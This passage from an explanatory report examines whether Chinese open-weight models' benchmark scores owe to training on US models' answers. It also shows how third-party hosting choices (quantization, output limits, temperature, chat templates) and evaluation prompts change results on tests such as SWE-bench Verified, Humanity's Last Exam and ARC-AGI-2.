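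Copying from Claude also doesn't easily explain the Chinese models' success at web search. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both beat Opus 4.5 by a wide margin on BrowseComp. A model trained on another model's answers can sometimes surpass it if the developer keeps only the correct ones, but such a large lead probably comes more from the developers' own training and search set-ups.

Zhipu itself disclosed a more limited use of US models. For maths and science training, it kept problems that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that "stronger teacher models", such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. By Zhipu's account, the US models helped select the problems, and GLM-5 learned from its own attempts. This method would improve GLM-5 mostly on problems that US models could already solve. It would help less with research problems at the limit of those models' ability, which may be one reason even GLM-5.1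 did poorly on CritPt.

A direct test would train two copies of the same base model, one with a US model's answers and one without, and compare them on old and new tasks. Public scores are a poor substitute because the companies differ in many other ways. Kimi K3 later did far better than Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, which weakens the idea that Chinese models can only imitate on familiar tests. But if Moonshot continued to train on US models' answers, as the advisory alleges, Kimi K3's progress may partly depend on them too.

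### The same weights on different servers

Companies that host an open-weight model choose how to run it, and a mistake in any of these choices can lower its score, even with the same released weights. They can store each parameter in fewer bits, which saves memory but introduces rounding errors. They limit how much text the model can read and generate, and they set its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. They also supply the software that turns its output into commands for tools.

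Moonshot AI began to receive reports of odd benchmark scores after it released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of them to wrong settings for how the model chooses tokens. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode and checks that users send the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Moonshot then compared outside hosts with its own service and found widespread differences.

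Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with a set of tests that hosts can use to check their copies of the model. The set includes the 2025 AIME because long answers can expose memory faults and rounding errors that don't show up in short ones. Other tests check whether the model calls tools at the right time and in the right format, since mistakes in tool calls add up over an agent's many steps. Moonshot sells its own hosting, so it has an interest in making other hosts look unreliable, but outside sources have confirmed some of the faults it describes.

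*Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports trouble with tool calls in Moonshot's Kimi K2. Part of the fix was to update Moonshot's chat template, a file that arranges the conversation and the list of tools into the text the model reads. Anyone who had downloaded the model before the update could get worse results from the same weights.

Artificial Analysis has measured the effect across hosts. It runs each open model on its own servers, following the developer's instructions, and uses that result as a reference. It then gives the same questions to commercial hosts. The first results, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published in August, varied widely:

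- Some hosts of GLM-5.2 scored half the reference or less on 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, because output limits cut the model off before it had finished reasoning.
- Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 22 percent on tool calls, compared with 37 percent for the reference.
- Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error.

The problem also affects open models from the US. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) noted surprising differences between hosts' scores for gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME.

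These results are close to worst cases for an ordinary benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* says the firm picks more of the hardest questions, where differences between hosts are easiest to see. If a host's output limit halved GLM-5's score of about 27 percent on the full Humanity's Last Exam, the model would lose 13 or 14 points. The same limit would probably lower its score less on easier tests with shorter answers.

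A careful tester can avoid most of this loss. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with eight bits per parameter instead of 16, because Zhipu seemed to offer customers the eight-bit version. Before relying on the results, it reproduced Zhipu's scores on GPQA Diamond and the 2026 AIME. This rules out a serious fault but not a small one, because CAISI's GPQA Diamond score had a standard error of 2 points and the AIME has only 30 problems.

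The instructions given to a model can affect its scores as much as hosting does. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored higher on maths with a Zhipu prompt containing only instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence, with no mathematical advice. The lower scores without the prompt may therefore come partly from correct answers that the grading program failed to recognise.

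If the other causes affected all the models about equally, faulty hosting accounts for no more than about two points of the Chinese models' average drop in the reruns of SWE-bench Verified. The US models are closed, so outsiders can't run faulty copies of them, yet their scores fell too. Averaged over the two reruns, the Chinese models lost one to two points more than Opus 4.5 and at most half a point more than GPT-5.2.

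Hosting could explain more of the difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the Chinese models lost more points than the US models did. The test has a time limit, so a slow host can lower a model's score even if it runs the model correctly. But hosting cannot explain the gap on ARC-AGI-2. Even if a bad host had halved GLM-5's score, the correct figure would be about 10 percent, still more than 40 points below GPT-5.2.
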